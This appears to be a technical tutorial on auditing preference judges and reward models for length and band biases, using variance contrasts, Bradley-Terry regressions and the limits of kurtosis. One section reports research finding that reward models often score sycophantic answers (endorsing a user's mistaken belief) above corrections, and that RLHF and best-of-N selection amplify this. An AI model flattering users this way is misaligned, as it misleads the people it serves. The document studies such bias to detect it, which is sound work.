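# Distributional diagnostics for bias in preference-model judgements

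## Preference judges and the outputs they choose

A preference judge is a model that compares two answers to the same prompt and returns a verdict on which is better. Developers train language models on these verdicts and use them to rank finished models, so if a judge systematically favours long answers, for example, that preference can spread to every model downstream. Distributional diagnostics can look for such preferences with little effort. An auditor splits a set of outputs into those the judge preferred and those it rejected, computes a number for each output, such as its length, and compares the two distributions. The main interest here is a preference for a narrow band of outputs, where those on either side tend to lose.

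### How preference pairs come about

A preference pair contains at least a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response (Shen, Sharma and Qin, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. The preferred response is the *chosen* output and the other is the *rejected* output. The *pool* is the set of outputs from which the pairs come, before any judging.

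Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" label records only which answer in a pair was better, and that both answers may be wrong or both right. The same answer can therefore be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

The procedure for collecting preferences affects the resulting data. Commonly, an annotator sees two answers side by side and marks a scale that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, and then reduced the mark to a win or loss before training. Other projects rate every answer separately and pair the top-rated answer with a randomly picked lower-rated one. With four answers to a prompt, the chosen output is then the best of four rather than the better of two, so the chosen group will usually differ more from the pool than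 under simple pairwise comparison, even though the judge's preferences are the same.

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large dataset of model answers graded by GPT-4. Each of 63,967 prompts went to four models drawn at random from a set of 17, which produced 255,864 answers in total. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt at once and graded each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The finished dataset holds 340,025 pairs.

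### Two kinds of judge

Human annotators are slow and expensive, and models now make many of the judgements. A *reward model* takes a prompt and one output and returns a single numerical score. Developers usually build one by training an existing language model on labelled pairs until the chosen output tends to score higher than the rejected one. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model instructed to pick the better of two answers or grade each one, and it needs no special training. Lambert writes that such judging became reliable with GPT-4-class models, and that earlier models were too inconsistent. He adds that frontier laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic comparisons find that AI-generated preferences perform about as well.

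Reward models and language-model judges are often used in the same pipeline. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on GPT-4's grades, so any preference GPT-4 had for a particular style could pass into UltraRM. The difference matters to an auditor because a reward model gives a score for every output, whereas a language-model judge may record only which output won.

### From scores to verdicts

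The standard link between scores and verdicts is a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If d is the score of output A minus the score of output B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

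To train a reward model, the developer uses the rule to find scores that make the known verdicts probable, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point lower.

The rule allows a score to depend on length, or on any other property, in any way. If the score keeps rising as answers get longer, the judge has a *directional preference*. If it peaks in the middle, the judge has a *band preference*. Suppose a judge deducts one point for every 50 words an answer is above or below 200 words. An answer of 210 words scores −0.2 and an answer of 80 words scores −2.4, so the first wins with a probability of 90%. Between answers of 230 and 150 words the gap is only 0.4, and the 230-word answer wins 60% of the time, so a log of this judge's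 verdicts would contain a fair number of wins by the lower-scoring answer.

The rule is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number per output captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and the pairs are independent of one another. These assumptions often fail in practice. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, adds that people's preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing. There is some evidence of the limits of a single number. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered verdicts from 25 annotators on each pair of answers to open-ended prompts. They found that reward models and language-model judges tracked human ratings less well on answers of similar quality that divided the annotators. A judge that gives each output one score has to compromise between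 people with different tastes. The rule is still a workable starting point for calculations about chosen and rejected groups.

### Six pairs, worked through

A *feature* is any number that an auditor can compute from an output. The simplest is word count, and others include the number of bullet points and the average surprise per token, which is low for text that a language model predicts well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and found that preference models are biased towards these features and diverge from human preferences. An auditor can measure length by counting words, but measuring vagueness requires another model, which makes errors of its own.

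The table gives word counts for six invented pairs.

| Pair | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 80 |
| 2 | 180 | 270 |
| 3 | 200 | 330 |
| 4 | 230 | 150 |
| 5 | 170 | 260 |
| 6 | 210 | 110 |
| **Mean** | **200** | **200** |
| **Variance** | **400** | **8,400** |

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of values. Each column has six values that add up to 1,200 words, so both means are 200 words. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. For the chosen outputs, the distances are 10, −20, 0, 30, −30 and 10. Their squares add up to 2,400, so the variance is 2,400 / 6 = 400. For the rejected outputs, the squares add up to 50,400, so the variance is 8,400. (Many statistics packages divide by one less than the number of values, here 5, which raises both variances by a fifth and leaves their ratio at 21.) The *standard deviation* is the square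 root of the variance and is measured in words, like the original values. It is 20 words for the chosen outputs and about 92 for the rejected ones.

In this table, the lengths differ in spread but not in mean, and the longer answer wins three of the six pairs. An auditor who checked only for a preference for long answers would therefore find nothing.

A *histogram*, which counts how many values fall into each of a series of intervals, gives more detail. With intervals of 50 words, all six chosen outputs fall between 150 and 249 words. The rejected outputs range from the 50–99 interval to the 300–349 interval, but none falls between 200 and 249. The mean and the variance don't show this gap. Other single-number summaries fall between the variance and the histogram in detail, including kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. Six pairs are far too few to support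 a conclusion about a real judge.

To compute such summaries, an auditor needs only the outputs and a log of which one won. They require neither the judge's weights nor new labels, so the same script runs on a reward model, a commercial language model or a published dataset whose judge is no longer available. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found no rigorous method for comparing preference datasets beyond summary statistics such as token counts. Lambert notes that verbosity and formatting habits are easier to detect than sycophancy, so an auditor who begins with countable features is starting with the easier biases.

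### What training does with a judge's taste

Developers train a language model, called the *policy*, to score highly with the judge, so a narrow preference in the judge changes what users read. If the judge's verdicts only ranked finished answers, the error would affect only those rankings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of that change for an idealised version of training, which maximises the judge's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy gives each output its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes. From this it follows that the average of any feature g changes by

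Cov(g, e^(β × score)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) over the starting model's outputs, and Z is the starting model's average of e^(β × score). A feature becomes more common exactly when it already goes together with high exponentiated scores in what the starting model writes.

The result also covers band preferences. Let g be 1 for answers of 150 to 250 words and 0 for all others, and suppose that half of the starting model's answers fall in the band. The share inside the band rises to 73% with β at 1 and to 95% with β at 3. If the starting lengths are symmetric around 200 words, the average length does not change, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the narrowing.

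Picking the best of several samples has a similar effect without any training. With four samples, the chance that all of them miss the band is one in 16, so about 94% of the selected answers lie inside it.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy. For each prompt that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Selecting the best of N samples then raised the rate of sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the prompts where correction scored higher, as the theory predicts. The test concerns a yes-or-no feature, and real training only approximates the ideal optimum, so the length-band figures above illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. *Reward Bias Substitution*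 (2026) cites related earlier work on length, in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data.

### Three things called "narrow"

Writers on preference data use "narrow" for three different conditions, and an auditor who confuses them will blame the wrong part of the pipeline.

A judge may favour outputs within a band of values. This can show up as a difference in spread between chosen and rejected outputs from the same pool, such as the variances of 400 and 8,400 in the table.

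A pool of responses may be narrow before any judging. If a model only writes answers of 170 to 230 words, the chosen and rejected responses will both have a small variance in length under any judge, even one that picks at random. This is a realistic possibility because developers prefer to collect pairs from the model they are training or from its close relatives. Shen and colleagues compared the two responses in each pair by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. Pairs in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with responses from one family of models, were much more alike than pairs in UltraFeedback, which mixes responses from 17 models to avoid sameness.

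Researchers disagree about how narrow model outputs are in general. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and the average similarity among one model's answers to one prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Even among same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the prompt accounts for a good part of the apparent sameness, but not all of it. A pool of answers can also be repetitive in its ideas and still vary a great deal in length, so an auditor has to check the pool's spread on the feature under study.

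Finally, a judge may give few distinct scores, which doesn't by itself show which outputs it prefers. Sometimes the grading scheme is the cause. For one version of their reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged four whole-number grades from 1 to 5, so over 255,000 answers could receive only 17 different scores. In other cases, called *score clustering*, a judge has a fine scale but still gives most outputs the same few scores whatever their quality. Coarse scores can hide a preference, because under the Bradley-Terry rule two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. The more ties there are, the more alike the chosen and rejected groups become, however strong the judge's preference among the outputs it scores differently.

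## How a judge's preference reshapes the two distributions

Every pair has one winner and one loser, so the chosen and rejected groups together contain every output the judge compared. This limits how a preference can change the two distributions and lets an auditor predict the pattern a given judge should produce in the log.

### The basic identity

Let p(x) be the density of a feature in the pool, which is roughly how common outputs with value x are. A developer draws two outputs independently from the pool and shows them to the judge. Let w(x) be the chance that an output with value x wins. The first output has value x and wins with density p(x)w(x). The same holds for the second output, so

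chosen density = 2p(x)w(x).

An output that doesn't win must lose, which gives

rejected density = 2p(x)(1 − w(x)).

The average of these two densities is p(x), the density of the whole pool. Exactly half of all outputs win, so w(x) always averages 1/2 over the pool.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the judge decides. The judge may be inconsistent, break the Bradley-Terry rule or ignore x, because w(x) averages over everything else that varies among outputs with that value, including their quality. The two answers also need not be independent. If a developer picks the second answer to differ from the first, the identity still holds as long as either answer was equally likely to come first, but w(x) is then the chance of beating an answer chosen this way rather than a random one.

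*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes a preference dataset in general as a distribution of prompts, two generators and a rule that gives the probability of each verdict. The developer controls everything except the verdicts. The identity covers the case where both generators are the same, which Zhang and Ranganath describe as common in open-source datasets.

An auditor can also recover w(x) from the two densities by dividing the chosen density by their sum. If an interval of lengths holds 30% of the chosen outputs and 10% of the rejected ones, outputs in that interval won 30 / (30 + 10) = 75% of their comparisons. The optimisation method in *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) relies on the ratio of the winning density to the losing density. Under the identity, this ratio is w(x) / (1 − w(x)), the odds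 that an output at x wins.

The division is necessary because a peak in the chosen group may only reflect a peak in the pool. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, which used about 90,000 records of listeners accepting or rejecting loudspeaker settings proposed by one of several models. If a model often proposed settings near the centre of the range, many accepted settings would lie there regardless of what listeners preferred. They therefore divided the density of the accepted settings by the density of all proposed settings. They also added a small constant to the denominator, because the ratio becomes unstable where few settings were proposed.

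The identity also ties the variances together:

pool variance = average of the chosen and rejected variances + (half the gap between their means)².

For the six pairs in the earlier table, the gap between the means is zero and the variances are 400 and 8,400, so all twelve answers together have a variance of 4,400. When the means are equal, a judge that narrows the chosen group must widen the rejected one.

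### Three judges on a normal pool

Suppose that the feature follows a standard normal distribution in the pool, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first judge picks at random. Every output wins half the time, so w(x) = 1/2 everywhere and both groups have the same distribution as the pool, with variance 1.

The second judge always picks the larger value, so w(x) is the share of the pool below x. The larger of two standard normal draws has mean 1/√π, or 0.56. The distribution of the smaller draw is its mirror image about zero, with mean −0.56, so both have the same mean square. Together the two groups make up the pool, whose mean square is 1, so each group's mean square is also 1. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/π, gives both groups a variance of 1 − 1/π = 0.68.

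The third judge always picks the value nearer to zero, so w(x) is the share of the pool farther from zero than x, which is 100% at zero, 32% at 1 and 5% at 2. Both means are zero by symmetry, so each variance is the average square. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, and the larger equals their average plus half that distance. For the squares of two draws a and b, the expected average is 1, and the distance is |a² − b²| = |a − b| × |a + b|. The sum and difference of two independent standard normal draws are independent, and each has an average absolute value of 2/√π. The average distance is therefore 4/π, and half of it is 2/π, or 0.64. This gives a chosen variance of 1 − 2/π = 0.36 and a rejected variance of 1 + 2/π = 1.64.

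| Judge | Mean, chosen | Mean, rejected | Variance, chosen | Variance, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger value wins | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Value nearer zero wins | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.64 |

The chosen group is narrower than the pool under both judges that have a preference, so a narrow chosen group alone doesn't show a band preference. A judge that prefers more of the feature cuts off the lower tail of the chosen group and the upper tail of the rejected group by the same amount. Rejected outputs that are more spread out than the chosen ones do indicate a band preference.

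The third judge reduces the variance of the chosen outputs as much as any judge can. A judge gathers its choices most tightly around a point by always picking the nearer output, and in a normal pool the variance is lowest when that point is the centre. Choosing within random pairs therefore can't reduce the chosen variance below 36% of the pool's. A lower figure suggests that the pool isn't normal or that the pairs weren't random.

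Real judges are less strict. Suppose a judge applies its rule to one pair in five and chooses at random for the rest, as might happen if coarse scores leave most pairs tied. If the rule is "nearer to zero", the variances are 0.87 and 1.13, which are still clearly different. If the rule is "larger", the means move to +0.11 and −0.11, but both variances stay at 0.99. A weak directional preference barely changes the variance because its effect is the square of a small shift in the mean, whereas a weak band preference changes the variance in direct proportion to its strength.

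### Skewed pools

The contrast can mislead if the pool is skewed, as lengths often are, with many short answers and a few very long ones. Suppose lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. If a judge always picks the shorter answer, the chosen group has a variance of 0.25 and the rejected group 1.25, a fivefold difference even though the preference is purely directional. The means, 0.5 for the chosen group and 1.5 for the rejected group, still show the directional preference.

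Taking logarithms of the lengths is a common remedy, and it works if the logarithms are roughly symmetric. With the exponential pool it overcorrects, giving a chosen variance of 1.64 and a rejected variance of 0.68, which reverses the contrast. A safer method is to rank all the outputs in the pool by length and replace each length with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution. If a judge always picks the shorter answer, or always the longer, its choices depend only on the ranking, so the chosen and rejected variances must then be equal, as in the table.

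### A correction from evolutionary biology

Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare animals that survived an event with the population before it. Survivors may vary less in size because medium-sized animals did best (stabilising selection) or because large animals died. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, derived methods for measuring selection solely from changes in the distribution of traits within a generation. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, recounts their two worked examples, which both compared living and dead animals after a storm. One used house sparrows that a nineteenth-century naturalist collected after a winter storm, and the other used bugs that Arnold collected along Lake Michigan.

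Biologists divide an individual's chance of surviving by the average chance. In a preference log, the average chance of winning is 1/2, so the same division turns w(x) into 2w(x). Multiplying the pool's density by 2w(x) gives the chosen density.

Phillips and Arnold (1989), in *Visualizing Multivariate Selection*, explain that directional selection changes the variance on its own, so only a change beyond that amount counts as evidence of stabilising selection. McGuigan (2011) gives the measure that makes the correction, the quadratic selection differential. In the terms of an audit it is

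C = chosen variance − pool variance + (chosen mean − pool mean)².

For the judge that always picks the larger value, C = 0.68 − 1 + 0.32 = 0. The random judge also scores 0, and the judge that always picks the value nearer zero scores 0.36 − 1 + 0 = −0.64. The correction is useful for a mixed judge, such as one that picks the larger value in three pairs out of five and the value nearer zero in the other two. Its chosen variance is 0.63, only slightly below the 0.68 of the judge that always picks the larger value, so we can't detect its preference for values near zero from the variance alone. But its chosen mean has moved by only 0.34, too little to account for the narrowing, and C is −0.25, exactly two fifths of the score for the judge that always picks the value nearer zero.

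Phillips and Arnold assume throughout that traits are normally distributed. C needs a similar condition, because on the exponential pool the judge that always picks the shorter answer scores −0.5 even though it has no band preference.

### Prompts that call for different lengths

So far the pool has been a single distribution. A real log covers many prompts, and the answers they call for vary widely in length, from a haiku to a business plan. Each pair contains one chosen and one rejected output for the same prompt, so this variation enters both groups equally and, by its size, obscures the judge's effect.

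Suppose that the typical length varies between prompts with a variance of 9, and answers to the same prompt vary around their typical length with a variance of 1, so the pooled variance is 10. A judge that always picks the answer nearer to the typical length for its prompt changes only the within-prompt variance, which becomes 0.36 for the chosen group and 1.64 for the rejected group. The pooled variances are then 9.36 and 10.64. The rejected group's variance is 4.5 times the chosen group's within a prompt, but only 1.14 times when prompts are pooled. An auditor could easily dismiss the pooled gap as noise, even though this judge has the strongest possible band preference.

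The remedy is to centre the feature within each prompt by subtracting the prompt's average from each of its values before pooling. This restores the variances to 0.36 and 1.64.

This calculation fails if a log has only two answers per prompt and the auditor subtracts their average from each. The chosen and rejected values then differ only in sign. For example, if an answer of 210 words beat one of 80, the values are +65 and −65. The two groups therefore have the same average square under any judge, so the contrast between them is always zero. The average has to come from other answers, such as extra ones to the same prompt from the same generator, which are easy to collect because they need no verdicts.

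Centring also assumes that the judge's preferred length varies with the prompt. Another judge might prefer answers of about 300 words whatever the question. On centred data, that judge would appear to prefer longer answers on some prompts and shorter answers on others, so raw length is the right feature for it. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of judge they are testing can run the analysis with both centred and raw lengths.

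### A direct test for a peak

Comparing variances ignores the pairing. A more direct test is to keep the pairs intact and check whether the judge's score rises and then falls with the feature.

Psychologists have worked with such scores for decades. *Multidimensional Unfolding* (De Leeuw, 2005) traces them to Clyde Coombs, whose unfolding model places people and the things they choose between as points in one space. Each person has an ideal point and picks the alternative closest to it. The judge that picks the value nearer to zero fits this model, with its ideal point at zero. *As you like it* (2018) notes that in such a model, too much of a feature can be just as undesirable as too little.

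*A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model* (DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, 1987) contrasts the unfolding model with the vector model, in which more of a desirable attribute is always better. It cites an earlier argument that this is wrong for most attributes, with money, happiness and health as possible exceptions. The vector model is the special case in which the ideal point is infinitely far away, so a directional preference is in effect a band preference whose centre no item can reach.

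Their formula for a pair leads straight to a test. If the ideal point is a, the chance that the output with value x beats the one with value x′ rises with

2a(x − x′) − (x² − x′²).

DeSarbo and colleagues turn this number into a probability with the normal curve. Under the Bradley-Terry rule the logistic function does the same job, and the test becomes a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

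log-odds that the first output wins = b(x − x′) + c(x² − x′²).

The auditor computes the two differences for each pair, then uses software to find the b and c that best predict the verdicts. If c is negative, the score curve bends downwards and peaks at −b / (2c).

If x is the answer's length in hundreds of words, b = 1.2 and c = −0.2, the score is 1.2x − 0.2x², which peaks at x = 1.2 / 0.4 = 3, or 300 words. The score is 1.8 at 300 words and 1.0 at both 100 and 500. This difference of 0.8 means the judge prefers a 300-word answer to either of the others with probability 0.69. The judge is equally likely to prefer a 100-word answer or a 500-word one.

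A regression with only the first term can miss this preference. Suppose the lengths in the pool are symmetric around 300 words. Every pair then has an equally likely mirror image, in which the shorter answer has the same chance of winning as the longer answer has in the original pair. The effects of the two pairs on b cancel, so the best-fitting b is zero and the auditor concludes that the judge has no length bias.

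An auditor can run a version of the test without software by sorting the pairs by average length and checking whether the longer answer's win rate falls from above 50% to below it as the average increases. This works because the right-hand side of the regression equals (x − x′) × (b + c(x + x′)), so the pair's average length determines which answer has the advantage. The longer answer tends to win when the average is below the peak, and the shorter one when it is above. In the six invented pairs from earlier, the longer answer won when the average was 145, 160 or 190 words, and the shorter answer won when it was 215, 225 or 265, so the crossing point is near 200 words.

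### When the pool lies on one side of the peak

The test can only find a peak that the pool covers. If the judge that peaks at 300 words is given only answers of 50 to 250 words, spread evenly, its score rises across the whole range, and a regression with only the first term finds a preference for longer answers of about 0.6 per hundred words. That description is fair within the range, but extended to new lengths it predicts that an 800-word answer will beat a 300-word one 95% of the time, when the actual figure is less than 1%.

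Adding the squared term helps only partly. Phillips and Arnold point out that a curve can bend downwards without peaking within the population's range, either because the benefit levels off or because the optimum lies beyond that range. Biologists disagreed about whether to call this stabilising selection. Lande and Arnold counted any downward curvature, while the traditional definition required a peak within the observed range. Phillips and Arnold kept the traditional meaning and proposed "nonlinear selection" as the broader term.

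The stricter definition is better for an audit. If no answer in the pool exceeds 400 words, a negative c with an estimated peak at 900 shows only that the judge rewards extra length less and less. To claim a band, the auditor needs a peak inside the pool and enough outputs on both sides of it to show that answers on both sides lose. If the pool doesn't reach far enough, the auditor needs to collect longer or shorter answers, because further analysis of the existing log can't settle the question.

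Even inside the pool, c is an average. Phillips and Arnold note that many different surfaces can produce the same coefficients, because the coefficients measure only the average slope and curvature over the population. A judge that accepts all lengths from 150 to 450 words equally and penalises anything outside that range can have the same b and c as one whose preference peaks smoothly at 300 words. Plotting w(x) from the two histograms would distinguish these judges.

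### Fitting the regression in practice

The method is old. Schönemann and Wang (1972), in *An Individual Difference Model for the Multidimensional Analysis of Preference Data*, combined a Bradley-Terry type of model with unfolding. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, fitted curved surfaces to paired comparisons, with an example from food testing. The software guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) covers models whose scores depend on measured features. It also covers order effects, similar to home advantage in sport, which an auditor can use to separate a judge's preference for the first answer it sees from its preference for a certain length.

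Conventions for the squared term differ. Svensson reminds biologists that their measure of curvature is twice the regression coefficient. In the example above, the coefficient is −0.2, so the biologists' measure would be −0.4. An auditor who put −0.4 into the formula −b / (2c) would place the peak at 150 words instead of 300.

The regression can include several features at once, which was the main advance in Lande and Arnold's paper. If answers of medium length also tend to have more bullet points, the regression can estimate how each feature relates to the verdicts while controlling for the other. Unmeasured features remain a problem, most importantly quality.

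Pooled verdicts may also peak at a value that no individual annotator favours. Suppose that half the annotators favour 100 words and the other half 500, each with the same curvature as before. A 300-word answer beats a 100-word one 31% of the time with the first group and 92% of the time with the second, or 61% overall. By symmetry, it also beats a 500-word answer 61% of the time. The combined log therefore shows a band preference centred on 300 words, and a reward model trained on this log may well acquire that preference.

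*PAL* (Chen, 2024) addresses such mixed preferences with a reward model that gives different people different ideal points. If the log identifies annotators, an auditor could likewise fit the regression to each one separately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotator identities are often missing.

### Pairs that break the identity

These results all assume that the two outputs in a pair come from the same pool, without prior selection. Many developers now build pairs differently. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional procedure, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, often five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen output and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected output.

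*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the density of the best of n answers as the pool's density multiplied by nQ^(n−1), where Q is the share of the pool with a lower score. With n = 2 the factor is 2Q, which matches the earlier identity because Q is then the chance of winning. With n = 5, an answer with a middling score (Q = 1/2) is 0.31 times as common among the chosen outputs as in the pool. The same holds among the rejected outputs, so the average of the two groups no longer matches the pool and is missing most of the middling answers.

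On a standard normal pool, the judge that always picks the larger value now gives both groups a variance of 0.45, with means at +1.16 and −1.16. The judge that prefers values near zero gives variances of 0.08 and 2.77, which average 1.43 instead of 1. The contrast between the groups still distinguishes the two judges, but it overstates the strength of the preference, and the floor of 0.36 no longer applies.

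Selecting the chosen and rejected answers from different numbers of samples distorts the diagnostic more. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best and worst of ever more samples stopped improving the trained model and could make it worse. They proposed taking the chosen answer from all n samples, with n as high as 200, and the rejected answer from only five. If the best of 100 samples is paired with the worst of five, a judge that always picks the larger value gives a chosen variance of 0.18 and a rejected variance of 0.45. An auditor who didn't know how the developer had built the pairs would see that the rejected variance was 2.5 times the chosen variance and wrongly diagnose a band preference.

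The effect is similar but milder when the best of four answers is paired with a random one of the other three, as in some datasets built from separate ratings. The same directional judge then gives variances of 0.49 and 0.70. In that design the auditor can at least rebuild the pool by weighting the chosen group by one quarter and the rejected group by three quarters, and then calculate C with the best-of-four group as the chosen one. A reward model is simpler to check because it scores single outputs. The auditor can draw a fresh sample from the pool, score every answer and look for a peak in the scores, without using pairs.

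The chosen and rejected distributions can also differ because different models wrote the answers. A developer may take every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weak one, without asking a judge. If the strong model's answers have a standard deviation of 20 words and the weak model's 90, the variances are 400 and 8,100, close to those in the six invented pairs, although no one has expressed a preference about length. If a judge compares the two models' answers, the chosen and rejected groups still average out to the combined pool. But w(x) depends partly on which model tends to write answers of length x, so a judge that favours the strong model for its accuracy will appear to favour its typical length as well. Comparing win rates separately for pairs in which both answers come from the same model removes this effect, provided the log records which model wrote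 each answer.

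## Kurtosis and what it measures

Kurtosis is the wrong tool for finding a judge that favours a narrow band, although textbooks long described it as the sharpness of a distribution's peak. Its formula averages the fourth power of each value's standardised distance from the mean, so it mainly reflects values in the tails.

### The formula

For a feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

K = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴.

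Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so statisticians usually subtract 3 and report the *excess kurtosis*, which is positive for distributions with more extreme values than a normal one and negative for those with fewer.

The fourth power makes distant values count much more than central ones. An output half a standard deviation from the mean contributes 0.06 to the average, and an output three standard deviations away contributes 81. In a normal distribution, the 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean supply less than 4% of the kurtosis, while the 5% beyond two standard deviations supply 55%. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, shows that values near the mean usually contribute little in other distributions too. He concludes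 that kurtosis indicates almost nothing about the shape of the peak and that its only unambiguous meaning is the extremity of the tails.

Two extreme cases illustrate this. A distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 with density 0.25/√|x| has an infinitely high peak at zero, yet its excess kurtosis is −0.22. A second distribution, with 999 of every 1,000 values spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the last one at −10 or 10, has a flat top and an excess kurtosis of about 51.

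Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, also interpret kurtosis as reflecting how widely z² varies around its average, where z is the standardised value. That average is always 1. Kurtosis is lowest when z² doesn't vary at all, which happens when half the values lie one standard deviation below the mean and half lie one above. K is then 1 and the excess kurtosis is −2.

The six invented pairs from earlier show that kurtosis has little to do with how narrow a distribution is. For the chosen lengths, the fourth powers of the distances from the mean of 200 words average 300,000. Dividing by the squared variance, 400², gives a kurtosis of 1.88, or an excess kurtosis of −1.1. The same calculation for the rejected lengths gives an excess kurtosis of −1.6. The two values are fairly close, although one variance is 21 times the other.

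### The normal pool again

The three judges that compared pairs from a standard normal pool give the following values.

| Judge | Excess kurtosis, chosen | Excess kurtosis, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Larger value wins | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Value nearer zero wins | 0.43 | −0.93 |

The judge that picks the value nearer zero does change the kurtosis of both groups. It chooses an output at a distance of 2 from zero only if the other output is even farther away, so only about one in 480 chosen outputs lies beyond 2. But a normal distribution with the chosen group's standard deviation of 0.60 would produce such a value only about once in 1,100, so the chosen group has slightly heavy tails for its width. The rejected group is nearly empty in the middle, because outputs close to zero are almost never rejected. Most rejected outputs fall into two humps, one on each side of zero, which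 pushes the kurtosis down towards that of the two-point distribution.

In this idealised case, kurtosis distinguishes a band preference from a directional one, but variance does so better. If the judge follows its rule in one pair in five and otherwise picks at random, the excess kurtosis is 0.27 for the chosen group and −0.24 for the rejected group, and the variances are 0.87 and 1.13. With 1,000 pairs, the gap between the variances is about four times its standard error (the typical size of its random error), while the gap in kurtosis is a little over twice its standard error.

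### How kurtosis misleads

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, kurtosis does not depend on scale. Suppose an output with value x wins with probability w(x) = 0.707 × e^(−x²/2), a clear band preference in which the win rate is 71% at zero, 43% at 1 and 10% at 2. Multiplying the normal pool by 2w(x) gives another normal distribution with half the variance, so the chosen group has an excess kurtosis of 0, the same as the pool. An auditor who looked only at the kurtosis of chosen outputs would miss this preference. The rejected group's excess kurtosis does change, to −0.67, but its variance of 1.5, three times that of the chosen group, is much easier to interpret.

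People often mistake kurtosis for a measure of spread. Vidmar and Vratanar found many illustrations on the internet that show two normal curves of different widths and label one high-kurtosis and the other low-kurtosis, although all normal curves have the same kurtosis. In *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* (2008), Liang, Wei and colleagues also warn that people confuse low kurtosis with high variance. Kurtosis can also stay the same while variance changes when the pool is skewed. If lengths follow an exponential distribution, a judge that always picks the shorter of two answers cuts the variance of the chosen lengths to a quarter of the pool's, but the excess kurtosis stays at 6.

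A single outlier can also dominate the kurtosis. Adding one value of 20 to 999 values from a standard normal distribution raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 83, but the variance only from 1 to 1.4. If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the equivalent is one answer of 2,300 words, perhaps from a model that kept repeating the same text. The group that receives that answer will have the higher kurtosis, however the judge sorted the other 999.

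Kurtosis also depends on the scale used to measure length. Taking logarithms can change it greatly, but switching from words to pages has no effect because it multiplies every value by the same number. If the logarithms of the lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the raw lengths have an excess kurtosis of 5.9 and the logged lengths have 0. Both figures describe the pool of answers before a judge chooses any, so an auditor who computed 5.9 for a set of chosen answers and took it as a sign of bias would be mistaking a property of the pool for an effect of the judge.

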